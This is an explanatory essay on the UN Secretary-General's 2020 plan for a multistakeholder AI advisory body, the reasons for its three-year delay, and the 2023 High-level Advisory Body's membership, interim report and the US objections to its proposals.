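# The UN's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and the three-year delay of its AI advisory body

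## What the 2020 Roadmap proposed for AI

In June 2020 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, announced that he intended to set up an advisory body on international cooperation in artificial intelligence (AI). It was to include governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. He launched an advisory body on AI three years and four months later, on 26 October 2023, with a different membership and task. He opened his speech that day, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with the chatbots, voice cloning and image generators of the previous year.

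The United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), usually called the Roadmap, is a report by Secretary-General António Guterres (document A/74/821). It is dated 29 May 2020, and Guterres presented it at a virtual meeting on 11 June, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. It has 96 paragraphs on internet access, open-source software, human rights online, cybersecurity and the bodies that deal with them. Seven paragraphs are about AI, and two of those, 88 and 89, set out the plan for the advisory body.

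### What a Secretary-General can do alone

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff but cannot bind its 193 Member States or approve the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly, where each Member State has one vote, approves that budget. The Secretary-General can usually set up an advisory group without a treaty or a vote by inviting people to serve, asking them for a report and paying for the work with extrabudgetary funding (voluntary contributions from governments and foundations).

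Guterres had done this in July 2018, when he convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel's terms of reference, included in its report *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), provided for 20 members, a small secretariat, donor money and a final report within nine months. Eight governments, including China, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, gave money or help in kind, as did four foundations and the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy.

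Some other plans in the Roadmap did depend on governments. Guterres wanted a statement on digital trust and security "endorsed by all Member States", and promised only that UN staff would keep exploring with them whether and how to pursue it. He attached no such condition to the AI body, so under the Roadmap he could have created it without waiting for a resolution. He still needed staff, money and willing participants, including some governments, because he wanted governments among the members.

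### From the High-level Panel to the round tables

Melinda Gates, of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired the Panel. Its other members included serving ministers, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf and the economist Jean Tirole. All served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations web page *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Amandeep Singh Gill and Jovan Kurbalija led the secretariat.

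The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation delivered its report in June 2019 and addressed AI in recommendation 3C. The Panel wanted designers to build autonomous systems so that people could explain the systems' decisions and be held accountable for their use. Audits and certification schemes would check whether AI systems met engineering and ethical standards, which governments would develop with other parties. The Panel also said that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. It ended the recommendation by calling for "enhanced digital cooperation" on how to apply such principles in different social settings, but did not request a new AI institution.

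That idea came up during the follow-up to the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Guterres gave this work to Fabrizio Hochschild, an Under-Secretary-General who was also preparing the UN's 75th anniversary. Hochschild's team wrote to more than 400 organisations and had received written replies from over eighty when it summarised the feedback in late 2019. The team reported political trouble over the recommendations on cybersecurity and on the overall arrangements for digital cooperation, where some larger countries were resisting. AI was not among the recommendations it listed as troubled. Respondents broadly agreed that AI should be ethical and centred on people. Some complained that the people shaping its regulation came from rich countries, and that developers exported the risks of testing to vulnerable populations. This is some evidence that no large power had yet objected to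 UN work on AI, but it is weak evidence about the advisory body, since nobody had asked the respondents about that proposal.

The team then set up eight round-table groups, one of them on AI. The plan gave each group three "champions", including one from the UN, and 10 to 20 "key constituents" from different regions. At their first virtual meetings, due in December 2019, the groups were to choose an outcome they could realistically reach by the autumn 2020 General Assembly session.

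One of the AI champions was a non-profit organisation that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies. The Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN* lists those who joined it in the group's recommendation: the governments of Finland and France, UN Global Pulse (the UN's data and innovation initiative), UNESCO and Hochschild's office. Together they recommended a multistakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation, meaning one that would involve companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. They gave it three aims:

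- to build capacity around the world for developing and using AI;
- to remedy the lack of representation in global discussions;
- to put AI to work for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the Roadmap's plans for AI, lists the same three aims in almost the same words. The proposal therefore seems to have come from this group, some time between December 2019 and May 2020, rather than from Gates and Ma's Panel.

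Finland was one of the governments behind the proposal, which is a little surprising. In comments on the Panel's report, its Ministry for Foreign Affairs and national internet governance forum had preferred to rely on existing mechanisms and avoid "unnecessary new institutions". The word "unnecessary" left room for a body that did something no other forum did. But Finland was wary of new institutions from the start, and the text that Guterres published shows the same wariness.

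### Three problems

In paragraph 56 of the Roadmap, Guterres based his case for the body on the fact that developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent AI forums or had too small a part in them, although they stood to gain a good deal from the technology. A footnote names some of the initiatives he meant. A coalition of mainly like-minded governments led the Global Partnership on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, ran a policy observatory. The engineers' association IEEE was writing technical standards, and the Partnership on AI brought its founding companies together with civil society.

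Guterres counted over 160 sets of principles on AI ethics and governance, written by individual organisations, countries and international groups, and found no common platform linking them. He also thought public administrations had too little expertise to oversee AI and decide where it might serve development. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, held a yearly summit called AI for Good to help with this, but he thought a broader and more systematic effort was necessary.

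Kurbalija, who by 2020 was running DiploFoundation, a training and research organisation for diplomats, doubted that these problems were specific to AI. In *Digital Roadmap*, he observed that the same gaps could "apply to any other digital policy issues". This is a fair point, because the Panel had counted more than a thousand mechanisms for digital cooperation of every kind, so many uncoordinated initiatives were normal in the field. Anyone who read paragraph 56 as a description of digital policy in general could reasonably ask why AI should have its own body.

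### Paragraphs 88 and 89

The purpose comes first. In paragraph 88 of the Roadmap Guterres tied the body to "inclusion, coordination, and capacity-building", which matches the three problems one for one. It would give guidance to him and to "the international community" on AI that is trustworthy, safe and sustainable, respects human rights and promotes peace. He then listed five kinds of member:

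- Member States
- relevant UN entities
- interested companies
- academic institutions
- civil society groups

All five are institutions. The 2018 Panel consisted of individuals who spoke for themselves, and the 39 members of the 2023 body also served in their personal capacity, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. A body of institutions is harder to put together. An individual can quickly accept an invitation, while a government must decide who will represent it and what that person may say. Other governments will also want to know why they have no seat. Guterres did not say whether he meant all 193 Member States, a rotating group or a handful of volunteers.

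Paragraph 89 switches from "will" to "could" when it describes what the body might do. The body could serve as a forum for sharing good practice and exchanging views on AI standards and compliance, and could publicise work elsewhere in the UN. It would do this "while taking into account existing mandates and institutions". Kurbalija saw deliberate caution in that phrase, and a shift among policymakers from treating AI as a separate field towards applying existing rules on human rights, liability and data protection. Guterres did not give the body power to set rules or require it to publish anything.

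The two paragraphs also leave unclear what kind of body was proposed. "Guidance" suggests a small group of advisers, while "a diverse forum" suggests a meeting place. At least one of the champions, the Future of Life Institute, had a meeting place in mind. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact*, sent to the UN in March 2023, still called for the advisory body, which it described as a forum open to all countries. It called separately for a panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A forum and an expert panel need different members, budgets and working methods.

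Guterres left most of the practical questions open. A comparison with the terms of reference for the 2018 Panel shows how much was missing.

| | High-level Panel (terms of reference, 2018) | AI advisory body (paragraphs 88 and 89, 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 members, including two co-chairs | Not given |
| Selection | Individuals, with a balance of gender, age, region and expertise | Five kinds of institution, no method of choosing among them |
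| Money | Donors | Not given |
| Staff | A small secretariat | Not given |
| Deadline | Final report within nine months | None |
| Reporting line | Report to the Secretary-General | Guidance to the Secretary-General and "the international community", no report required |

The comparison shows how much work remained in June 2020 before anyone could issue an invitation, and that Guterres and his staff had a recent template to work from. It is somewhat unfair, since terms of reference exist to settle such things and a policy report can leave them for later.

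Guterres committed himself less firmly to the AI body than to some other proposals in the Roadmap. He wrote "I will establish" about a coalition on digital inclusion, which would speak for people who were missing out on digital technology. He wrote "I intend to appoint" about a Technology Envoy, a senior official who would lead the UN's work in this area, and named 2021 as the year. For the AI body he wrote "I intend to establish" and gave no year. Kurbalija ranked the Secretary-General's own undertakings from strongest to weakest and put the AI body fourth of five, behind the coalition, the Envoy and a network for digital training.

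The verb "intend" shouldn't be given too much weight, because Guterres also used it for the Envoy, a post he did fill, although it soon fell vacant. The coalition was also easier to promise, since he described it as "an informal network" of like-minded governments and groups, with no seats to distribute. The missing date matters more, because without one the AI body was never officially late.

### Weapons, deepfakes and advanced AI

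The Roadmap discusses the dangers of AI only briefly. Guterres warned that the technology could compromise people's safety and agency. His examples were lethal autonomous weapons, which might make life-and-death decisions without human intervention, and deepfakes, synthetic media that people had already used to influence public opinion. He added that facial recognition and digital identification must not erode human rights or deepen inequality.

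The Secretary-General repeated his call for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which the Panel had supported, and noted that governments were discussing the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. He gave the advisory body no part in those talks. The Future of Life Institute later argued that the treaty was too narrow a setting, because 67 Member States did not belong to it and its scope excluded subjects such as arms races and the use of autonomous weapons by non-state groups. The institute saw this as a reason to have the advisory body, where any country could raise any question about AI.

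The Roadmap contains nothing about AI systems far more capable than those of 2020, loss of human control, or catastrophic accidents or misuse. The closest it comes is the word "safe" in paragraph 88. Such concerns had already reached the UN. In February 2019 a group of researchers had sent the Panel a proposal for international AI governance, *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), which called for a UN regime that would anticipate "fast-progressing AI technologies" and forecast future risks. Guterres illustrated AI with navigation, content recommendations, genome sequencing and a forecast that it would add nearly $4 trillion in value to world markets by 2022. Kurbalija, who sorted the whole Roadmap by subject, found that it dealt mainly with development. A government official reading the Roadmap during the pandemic, in the summer of 2020, would have found good reasons to want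 the AI body eventually but hardly any reason to want it that year.

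## Why the body was not set up between 2020 and early 2023

UN staff began consulting on the AI body within months of the Roadmap's launch and still listed it as a project in development at the end of 2021. After that, public mentions of it dwindled. The UN's progress reports from these years give no reason for the delay. When officials revived the plan in 2023, the UN web page *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* covered the three years in one sentence, which stated that a body "initially proposed in 2020" was "now being formed". The causes of the delay therefore have to be inferred.

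### The paper trail

In October 2020 Saudi Arabia hosted a round table on the proposal during its Global AI Summit in Riyadh. According to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia hosts key meeting to discuss establishment of UN advisory body* (2020), the participants held "preliminary discussions on the feasibility" of the body. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Ethiopia took part, and Yu Ping Chan, a senior programme officer from the UN, opened the session. The speakers the newspaper quoted talked about AI in general, such as using it to make teaching cheaper, not about who should sit on the body or who would pay for it.

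"Feasibility" is a cautious word to use four months after Guterres wrote that he intended to establish the body. The newspaper also reported that he intended "to start discussions" on forming one, which is weaker than what he wrote. The newspaper's wording may be a loose paraphrase, or it may reflect how his staff were presenting the plan to governments.

Governments, civil society groups and UN entities organised other consultations that year. In April 2021 the Envoy's Office, which Guterres had created a few months earlier to carry out the Roadmap, issued its first progress report, *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (United Nations, 2021). The Office wrote that consultations on the AI body "also continue", including on an online platform. It gave no next step or date for the AI body, though it gave both for several other projects. For example, it expected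 preliminary results on internet access in the second quarter of 2021.

Six months later, the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology gave a longer account of its work in *Implementation of Outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2021), which did not mention the body. Neither did the United Nations' second progress report, *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (July 2022). That report mentions AI only once, in a passage quoted from another document.

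Two documents from December 2021 suggest that work had not stopped by that October. The first is *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a catalogue by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ITU's Secretary-General, Zhao (2021), announced it in *UN activities on AI report to launch at WTPF-21*, for a forum that met from 16 to 18 December. In the catalogue's entry on the proposal, the Envoy's Office "is coordinating the implementation", the start date is June 2020 and the status is "Development". The 2020 edition also listed the project, so some of the text may be old, but somebody had revised the entry, because the Envoy's Office did not exist in 2020. An undated ITU web page has the same description and probably comes from the same period, so it is not evidence of later activity.

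The second is a speech that Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, then running the Envoy's Office, gave on 4 December 2021 at a conference organised by Tsinghua University and the UN Development Programme. In the United Nations' *Remarks at International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021), she mentioned "the Secretary-General's proposal to establish a new multistakeholder body" and praised its attention to the Global South. Eighteen months after the Roadmap, the body was still a proposal, and she announced no next step.

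The AI body's absence from the July 2022 progress report is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that report covered only selected highlights. It also left out a digital training facility that ITU and the UN Development Programme had launched in August 2021. Still, the 2021 and 2022 progress reports share most of their headings, and the 2021 report had a paragraph on the AI body, under "Addressing Digital Challenges and Online Risks", that the 2022 report lacked. The plan seems to have stayed formally open with no visible step after the consultations, until the Office no longer thought it worth reporting.

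### Eighteen months without an Envoy

Guterres named Fabrizio Hochschild as Technology Envoy on 22 January 2021. Within days he put Hochschild on leave while UN investigators looked into three women's complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, Reuters reported. Hochschild denied wrongdoing and later challenged the investigators' findings, which the UN did not publish, according to PassBlue's article *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be*. In December 2021 he asked the UN's internal court, the United Nations Dispute Tribunal, to suspend a decision not to renew his contract. The judge did not rule on the complaints. She rejected the request in *Hochschild v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2021) because the UN had meanwhile extended the contract to 31 January 2022, which left nothing to decide.

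According to PassBlue, Guterres appeared unable to name a successor while the case was open. Spatolisano ran the office in the meantime, on top of her job as an Assistant Secretary-General in the UN's economic and social department. The UN advertised the post only around the turn of the year, according to the campaign group Global Partners Digital's *Will the UN Step Up Transparency on the Tech Envoy Selection Process?* (2022), which complained about the short deadline and lack of publicity. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022) announced Gill's appointment on 10 June 2022, and he started work on 18 July.

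The vacancy is the most obvious explanation for the stall, and the dates fit fairly well. By January 2021 the consultations had run for about half a year, and the next step was to use them to draft terms of reference and choose members. A caretaker with another full-time job was badly placed to decide which governments would get seats and persuade ministers and company heads to take part. Hochschild had also overseen the round tables that produced the proposal, so the Office lost the senior official who knew it best.

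However, at least one person who knew the AI work remained. Chan, who had opened the Riyadh meeting, was still listed as the project's contact in the ITU catalogue at the end of 2021. The Office also took on new AI work without an Envoy, joining other UN bodies in October 2021 to launch AI for Road Safety, an initiative to reduce traffic deaths and injuries.

### What moved during the vacancy

Several other parts of the Roadmap advanced in the same months. ITU and the Envoy's Office agreed on targets for internet access by 2030, and a coalition that ITU had launched to connect the hardest-to-reach communities collected almost 400 pledges worth more than $25 billion. The table compares six items across the two progress reports.

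| Roadmap item | Who led the work | April 2021 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity targets for 2030 | ITU, with UNICEF and others | Framework in preparation | Targets in place |
| Leadership Panel for the Internet Governance Forum | UN economic and social department, with the Envoy's Office | Public consultation held | Guterres about to establish it |
| Guidance on human rights checks for new technology | UN human rights office | In preparation | Still in preparation |
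| Measures of digital inclusion | UN Women, Canada and Mexico | Expert meetings in April and June | No mention |
| Statement on digital trust and security | UN Secretariat | Talks with Member States | No mention |
| AI advisory body | Envoy's Office | Consultations under way | No mention |

The projects that moved furthest had a large organisation behind them. ITU, for example, had statisticians who could work out what "meaningful" internet access meant, whoever was Technology Envoy. UNESCO and UN Global Pulse were champions of the AI round table, but only Guterres could invite people to advise him as Secretary-General, and the Envoy's Office was preparing that invitation. The work on digital inclusion is an exception, since it had UN Women behind it and also vanished from the second report. Still, the pattern suggests how the vacancy could delay the AI body without delaying the whole Roadmap.

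The Leadership Panel is the closest comparison, because it too was a new multistakeholder group whose members Guterres would choose. It had only ten seats for eminent people and belonged to an existing forum with its own mandate and secretariat, and the UN had sent every Member State a questionnaire about it. Guterres still had not established it more than two years after the Roadmap. An AI body with no parent forum and an undecided number of seats could well have taken longer, even with an Envoy in post throughout. The Panel was nearing completion as Gill took over, which would fit the idea that such appointments had been waiting for an Envoy, but the Office did not connect the two events.

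### Money and staff

The Envoy's Office depended on extrabudgetary funding, mainly from European countries and foundations. PassBlue reported in late 2021 that the office's budget covered only February to December of that year, and that three people from the UN's 75th-anniversary team worked there alongside Spatolisano. Guterres reportedly discussed the vacant Envoy post with a European Union official, and sources told PassBlue that the ideal candidate would bring long-term funding or win the General Assembly's approval to pay for the post. With such short-term funding, the office could hardly promise staff to an advisory body for several years.

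The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology also had a heavy workload. It reported that in 2021 it supported eight round tables with over 100 governments, agencies, companies and civil society groups. Its staff spoke at more than 50 outside events and organised or addressed over ten more in a single week of the General Assembly.

Lack of money is less convincing as a separate cause. Donors had paid for the High-level Panel in 2018, and the 2023 body also sought donor funding. The UN Development Programme's trust-fund records include an application for donors to support that body's work "in the face of pressing technical breakthroughs" (UNDP 2023). The Office's reports from 2021 and 2022 mention no such request for the earlier plan. Donors may have turned the UN down privately, but more likely nobody had a finished plan to show them. The shortage of staff probably mattered more,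 because someone had to write the plan before anyone could fund it.

### No mandate and no deadline

Guterres did not need the General Assembly's approval for the AI body, so no government was waiting for a result and no official had to account for a missed date. In May 2022, however, the President of the General Assembly circulated a summary of consultations that invited the UN system to develop the digital agreement Guterres had proposed in 2021, in preparation for a planned summit. A small office responsible for both tasks would sensibly prioritize the agreement, which governments had requested.

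But the lack of a mandate alone cannot have stopped the project. Guterres had set up the 2018 Panel without one, and he could have set a deadline for the AI body at any point in these years. The missing mandate made delay easy, but there must be another reason he let it continue.

### Other forums for AI

Canada, France, a dozen other governments and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI on 15 June 2020, four days after Guterres presented the Roadmap. It brought governments and experts together to work on the responsible use of AI, which was part of what he intended. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Most of the world's governments had now accepted a single text, whereas Guterres had earlier counted many competing sets of principles.

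France and UNESCO were both champions of the UN round table that had recommended the advisory body. Each now had its own AI project, and their enthusiasm for a third may have cooled as a result, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The UN also had many AI projects already. Zhao counted over 200 across 40 UN agencies and bodies in 2021, and ITU and UNESCO already chaired a working group to coordinate the agencies. The Roadmap had promised to respect "existing mandates and institutions", and taking that promise seriously meant consulting many of them.

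The Global Partnership and UNESCO's recommendation are a fairly weak explanation for the delay. Guterres had already cited the partnership in the Roadmap as part of the problem. UNESCO's recommendation gave governments common principles but no standing forum where they could discuss AI with companies and researchers. Both were still in place in 2023, when Guterres went ahead with the body. They may have made it seem less urgent in 2021, but they did not make it impossible or redundant.

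### Our Common Agenda and the Global Digital Compact

In September 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his report on reforming international cooperation. He proposed a Summit of the Future in 2023, where governments would agree on a Global Digital Compact, shared principles for digital technology. He listed internet access, personal data, human rights online and misleading content as possible subjects, and added that the Compact "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence". The new plan made AI one topic in a broad agreement, whereas the Roadmap had proposed a separate body for it. Regulation was, however, a more ambitious aim than the exchange of good practice he had suggested for that body.

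The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology quickly changed direction and had begun work on the Compact by October 2021. Its November slide presentation, *Progress Made in WSIS Implementation & Follow-up* (2021), ended with *Our Common Agenda*, the summit and the Compact. In her December speech, Spatolisano cited both the Roadmap's advisory body and the call for more global regulation in *Our Common Agenda*, so for a time the Office saw no conflict between the two plans.

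By July 2022 the Compact filled the last three pages of the United Nations progress report. The Office was setting up internal working groups, consulting governments and other parties, and collecting submissions from the public. It also planned to use the Roadmap's round tables for "important inputs towards the Compact". If the AI round table was used this way too, the people who had designed the advisory body were now helping to prepare the Compact instead.

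This shift explains why so little happened even after the vacancy ended. Gill was unusually well qualified to revive the AI body. He had helped lead the secretariat of the 2018 Panel, chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons and worked on the draft of UNESCO's recommendation. But in Swissinfo's *'If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy'*, an interview given as he changed jobs in July 2022, the institutional plan he talked about was the Compact. He hoped it would become "the document of reference" for countries struggling with digital change, and that governments, companies and civil society would meet regularly at the UN to review how they were applying it. He declined to single out one priority for his office. He said the technology that worried him personally was the metaverse, meaning virtual worlds where people might spend much of their time.

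One interview is weak evidence of Gill's plans, but the events of the following months are consistent with it. The *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), published that April, describes an online exercise in which participants answered a survey and then voted and commented on proposals, including some about the UN's role. UN staff had held a similar consultation about the advisory body in 2020, but this one was for the Compact. The UN called for nominations to the Advisory Body about a year after Gill arrived, when ChatGPT had already made AI a concern for heads of government.

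A new Envoy needs some months to hire staff and find money, so part of that year's delay is unsurprising. But if the empty post had been the main obstacle, Gill should have started work on the body soon after he took the job. Most likely, different things held the plan back at different times. The consultations of 2020 were slow, but not unusually so given the pandemic and how much Guterres had left undecided. From January 2021 the Office lacked a leader who could turn the consultations into a list of members, and it had few staff to do the preparation. From September 2021 it had a bigger project that governments were following, and the Envoy's arrival did not change that.

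This account fits the dates, but so does the possibility that one or more governments privately told UN staff they did not want the body. Diplomats seldom publish such objections. The evidence for this is weak: officials were still discussing "feasibility" in Riyadh, and some larger countries had resisted other parts of the Panel's 2019 report. The Envoy's Office reported that it consulted governments about the AI body in 2020 and 2021, but its progress reports do not record their answers.

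## How the body was formed in 2023 and what it recommended

### What restarted the plan

Guterres revived the proposal for an AI body in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), a policy brief on what governments should put in the Compact, he complained that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He asked Member States to establish a high-level advisory body for AI as part of the Compact. Its members could come from nearly the same five groups as in the Roadmap, and they would meet regularly to consider how regions, countries and industries were governing AI.

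The revived plan was therefore still for a standing forum. In 2020 Guterres had meant to create it himself, but now governments would have to. They were not due to adopt the Compact until September 2024, so the body could hardly have met before then.

Within weeks Guterres decided not to wait. On 12 June he told reporters, "It's my intention to create a high-level advisory body", according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He had used almost the same words in 2020, but this time he gave a date for appointing the members, which The Independent reported as September. He also said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

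The reason Guterres gave most often was the technology itself. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres (2023) said that the loudest warnings about generative AI came from its own developers, some of whom compared it to nuclear war as a threat to humanity. On 18 July, the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) told governments that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and that he had been "shocked and impressed". He warned of terrorist and criminal use, disinformation and malfunctioning systems, and said governments had too few people who understood AI. He was convening an advisory board "as a first step", to report on options for global governance by the end of the year.

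Guterres's tone was calmer at the launch in October. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he declined to go into "a host of doomsday scenarios" and talked mostly about development, inequality, bias and false information. He did not mention the 2020 proposal or explain the delay in either the July or the October speech.

Guterres did not say that he was competing with other forums, but the dates make this plausible. In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began what became the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. By June Britain was planning a summit on AI safety. Guterres supported it but thought "serious work" should come first, ThePrint reported. He launched the UN advisory body six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, and attended the summit's second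 day. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the law professor David Kaye (2024) described these months as a global competition for leadership over AI regulation.

In its funding application, *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the Envoy's Office wrote of a "window of opportunity" to bring together other initiatives, including those of the G7 and the European Union. This does not prove that Guterres chose the date with Bletchley in mind, because he had planned to appoint the members in September and the selection may have run late.

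The Compact had earlier drawn the Office's attention away from the AI body, but now it created a deadline. Governments would soon be negotiating its text on AI, and Guterres wanted them to have proposals by then. But the Compact was under way well before ChatGPT appeared, so it does not explain the timing by itself. The public reaction to ChatGPT best explains why the plan restarted in 2023, and the rival forums help explain why Guterres stopped waiting for Member States.

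### From 2,000 names to 39 members

The UN took nominations from Member States and through a public call, which closed on 31 August. It received more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The UN human rights office ran the selection jointly with the Envoy's Office, which invited UN Women to help.

The body's planned size grew from "up to 32 experts", the figure on an earlier United Nations web page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, to 38 and a secretary in the terms of reference. The extra seats presumably made it easier to balance regions and professions. Guterres announced all 39 names on 26 October. The group had 20 women and 19 men, from 33 countries.

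Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, chaired the Advisory Body. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists at least seven people with posts in national governments, including the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. The members also included OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and Microsoft's head of responsible AI. Two Chinese professors, the director of a Russian university's AI centre, Technology Envoy Gill, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival, were members too.

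Donors paid for the work. In November the Envoy's Office applied to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund for $357,581 to cover twelve months, with about 70 percent for travel and $60,000 for personnel. On 16 November, three weeks after the launch, the fund allotted up to $264,263 to bring members to New York for a two-day meeting in December, and up to $63,317 for help with drafting the first report. The application does not name the donors, and the sum is too small to have funded a whole secretariat. Even so, costs this low suggest that lack of money was not the main obstacle in 2021.

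In the United Nations application's table of risks, the Office rated it "very likely" that AI or its governance would develop faster than efforts toward a global approach.

### The 2020 and 2023 designs compared

The terms of reference, printed in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), settled most of the questions Guterres left open in the Roadmap. The table also includes the May 2023 version, which was much closer to the Roadmap than to the body he launched five months later.

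| | Roadmap, June 2020 | Policy brief, May 2023 | Terms of reference, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Secretary-General | Member States, through the Compact | Secretary-General |
| Who sits | Five kinds of institution | Government experts, UN entities, industry, academic institutions, civil society groups | 38 individuals in a personal capacity, plus a secretary |
| Task | Inclusion, coordination and capacity-building | Considering how others govern AI and how their standards could fit together | Analysis and recommendations on international governance |
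| Output | Guidance, no report required | Published results, with recommendations "where relevant" | Two reports |
| Lifespan | Not given | Regular meetings, no end date | One year, which the Secretary-General could extend |
| Deadlines | None | None | 31 December 2023 and 31 August 2024 |
| Staff and money | Not given | Not given | Small secretariat in the Envoy's Office, donor money |

The advisory body's final design was closer to that of the 2018 High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation than to the 2020 proposal. Like the Panel, it had two chairs and a small secretariat funded by donors. The similarity was probably deliberate, since the Envoy's Office wrote in its funding application that it had drawn lessons from supporting the Panel.

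By choosing individuals, Guterres avoided having to decide which governments and companies would have a seat. But a group of experts with a one-year term could not be the standing forum that at least one of the 2020 champions had wanted. It could only recommend that others create one.

### The interim report

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its first report, *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after the launch and ten days early. The members agreed that AI had a "global governance deficit". A few companies in even fewer countries controlled AI development and took most of the rewards, while many communities in the Global South had no part in discussions about it.

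They proposed five principles:

- AI governance should include everyone and benefit everyone.
- It should serve the public interest.
- It should develop together with rules on data.
- It should be universal and involve many kinds of participant.
- It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments.

They also listed seven functions that international institutions could perform, ranging from the softest, horizon scanning and building scientific consensus, to the hardest, setting and enforcing binding norms. They did not yet say which functions the UN should take on.

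Kaye, who had been the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, welcomed the attention to poorer countries and international law but found the principles too vague to decide real cases. The members wanted both to protect personal data and to make it easier to use, but gave no rule for when the two conflict. He was surprised that they never mentioned the UN human rights office, which had already worked on AI. He also thought their proposals were poorly suited to their concern that a few companies held too much power, because they emphasised making national rules compatible, which large companies want anyway, and ignored competition law.

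The members answered some of this criticism in their final report. They named the human rights office as a source of staff and expertise, and they added a proposal on data. They conceded little on competition, writing that antitrust policy belonged to national and regional authorities and hoping that better access to training data would limit further concentration. Kaye's objection therefore largely stands, although a UN advisory group could probably have done little about antitrust beyond recommending that governments use it.

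### Resistance from Washington

In early 2024, the Advisory Body held 18 sessions on particular subjects with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. On 25 March, it told Member States it was considering a scientific panel reporting every six months, a high-level group meeting yearly, a forum on technical standards, a partnership to help developing countries, a fund with an initial $10 billion, and a small AI office at the UN.

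The Biden administration objected to nearly all of it. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), a report for the development news service Devex, quoted a confidential paper the United States had given to other governments. American officials called any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. They doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions and thought a new forum might duplicate the Internet Governance Forum. They preferred to strengthen existing agencies. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, would consider how AI could improve food security.

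The dispute was partly about who would have influence. China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, with governments in charge. The United States and its allies preferred arrangements that gave companies and technical experts a larger role. Lynch also reported a turf war inside the UN, where ITU and UNESCO argued that they were already doing what Gill proposed. The 2020 proposal may have met similar objections in private, but the objections described here date from 2024, when much more was at stake, so they are poor evidence about 2021.

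In *UN attempts AI power grab*, an opinion article for the transatlantic think tank CEPA, former US Commerce Department official Fiona Alexander criticized both the process and the proposals. She called the consultations perfunctory and noted that the main ideas had appeared in a draft of the Compact while the Advisory Body was still debating them. That timing is awkward for a group that was supposed to be independent, but the members had presented those ideas to governments in March, and Guterres had announced from the start that their work would feed into the Compact.

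The members made some concessions in the final report. They reduced the scientific panel's main report to one a year, dropped the $10 billion figure and described what a "relatively modest fund" could do. But they kept all six institutions in some form and proposed holding the governance meetings twice a year instead of once. They answered the American argument by saying that many UN agencies dealt with AI, but none had a mandate to cover the whole subject.

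### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024, nearly three weeks after the deadline. The report expressed a "majority consensus", so individual members did not have to agree with every point.

Its best-known finding concerns who takes part in AI governance. The members took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted which governments had joined each one, in most cases by endorsing a text:

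- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from 2019
- the AI principles of the G20, from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty, from 2022 to 2024
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, from 2022
- a statement by G7 ministers, from 2023
- the declaration from the Bletchley summit, from 2023
- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit, from 2024

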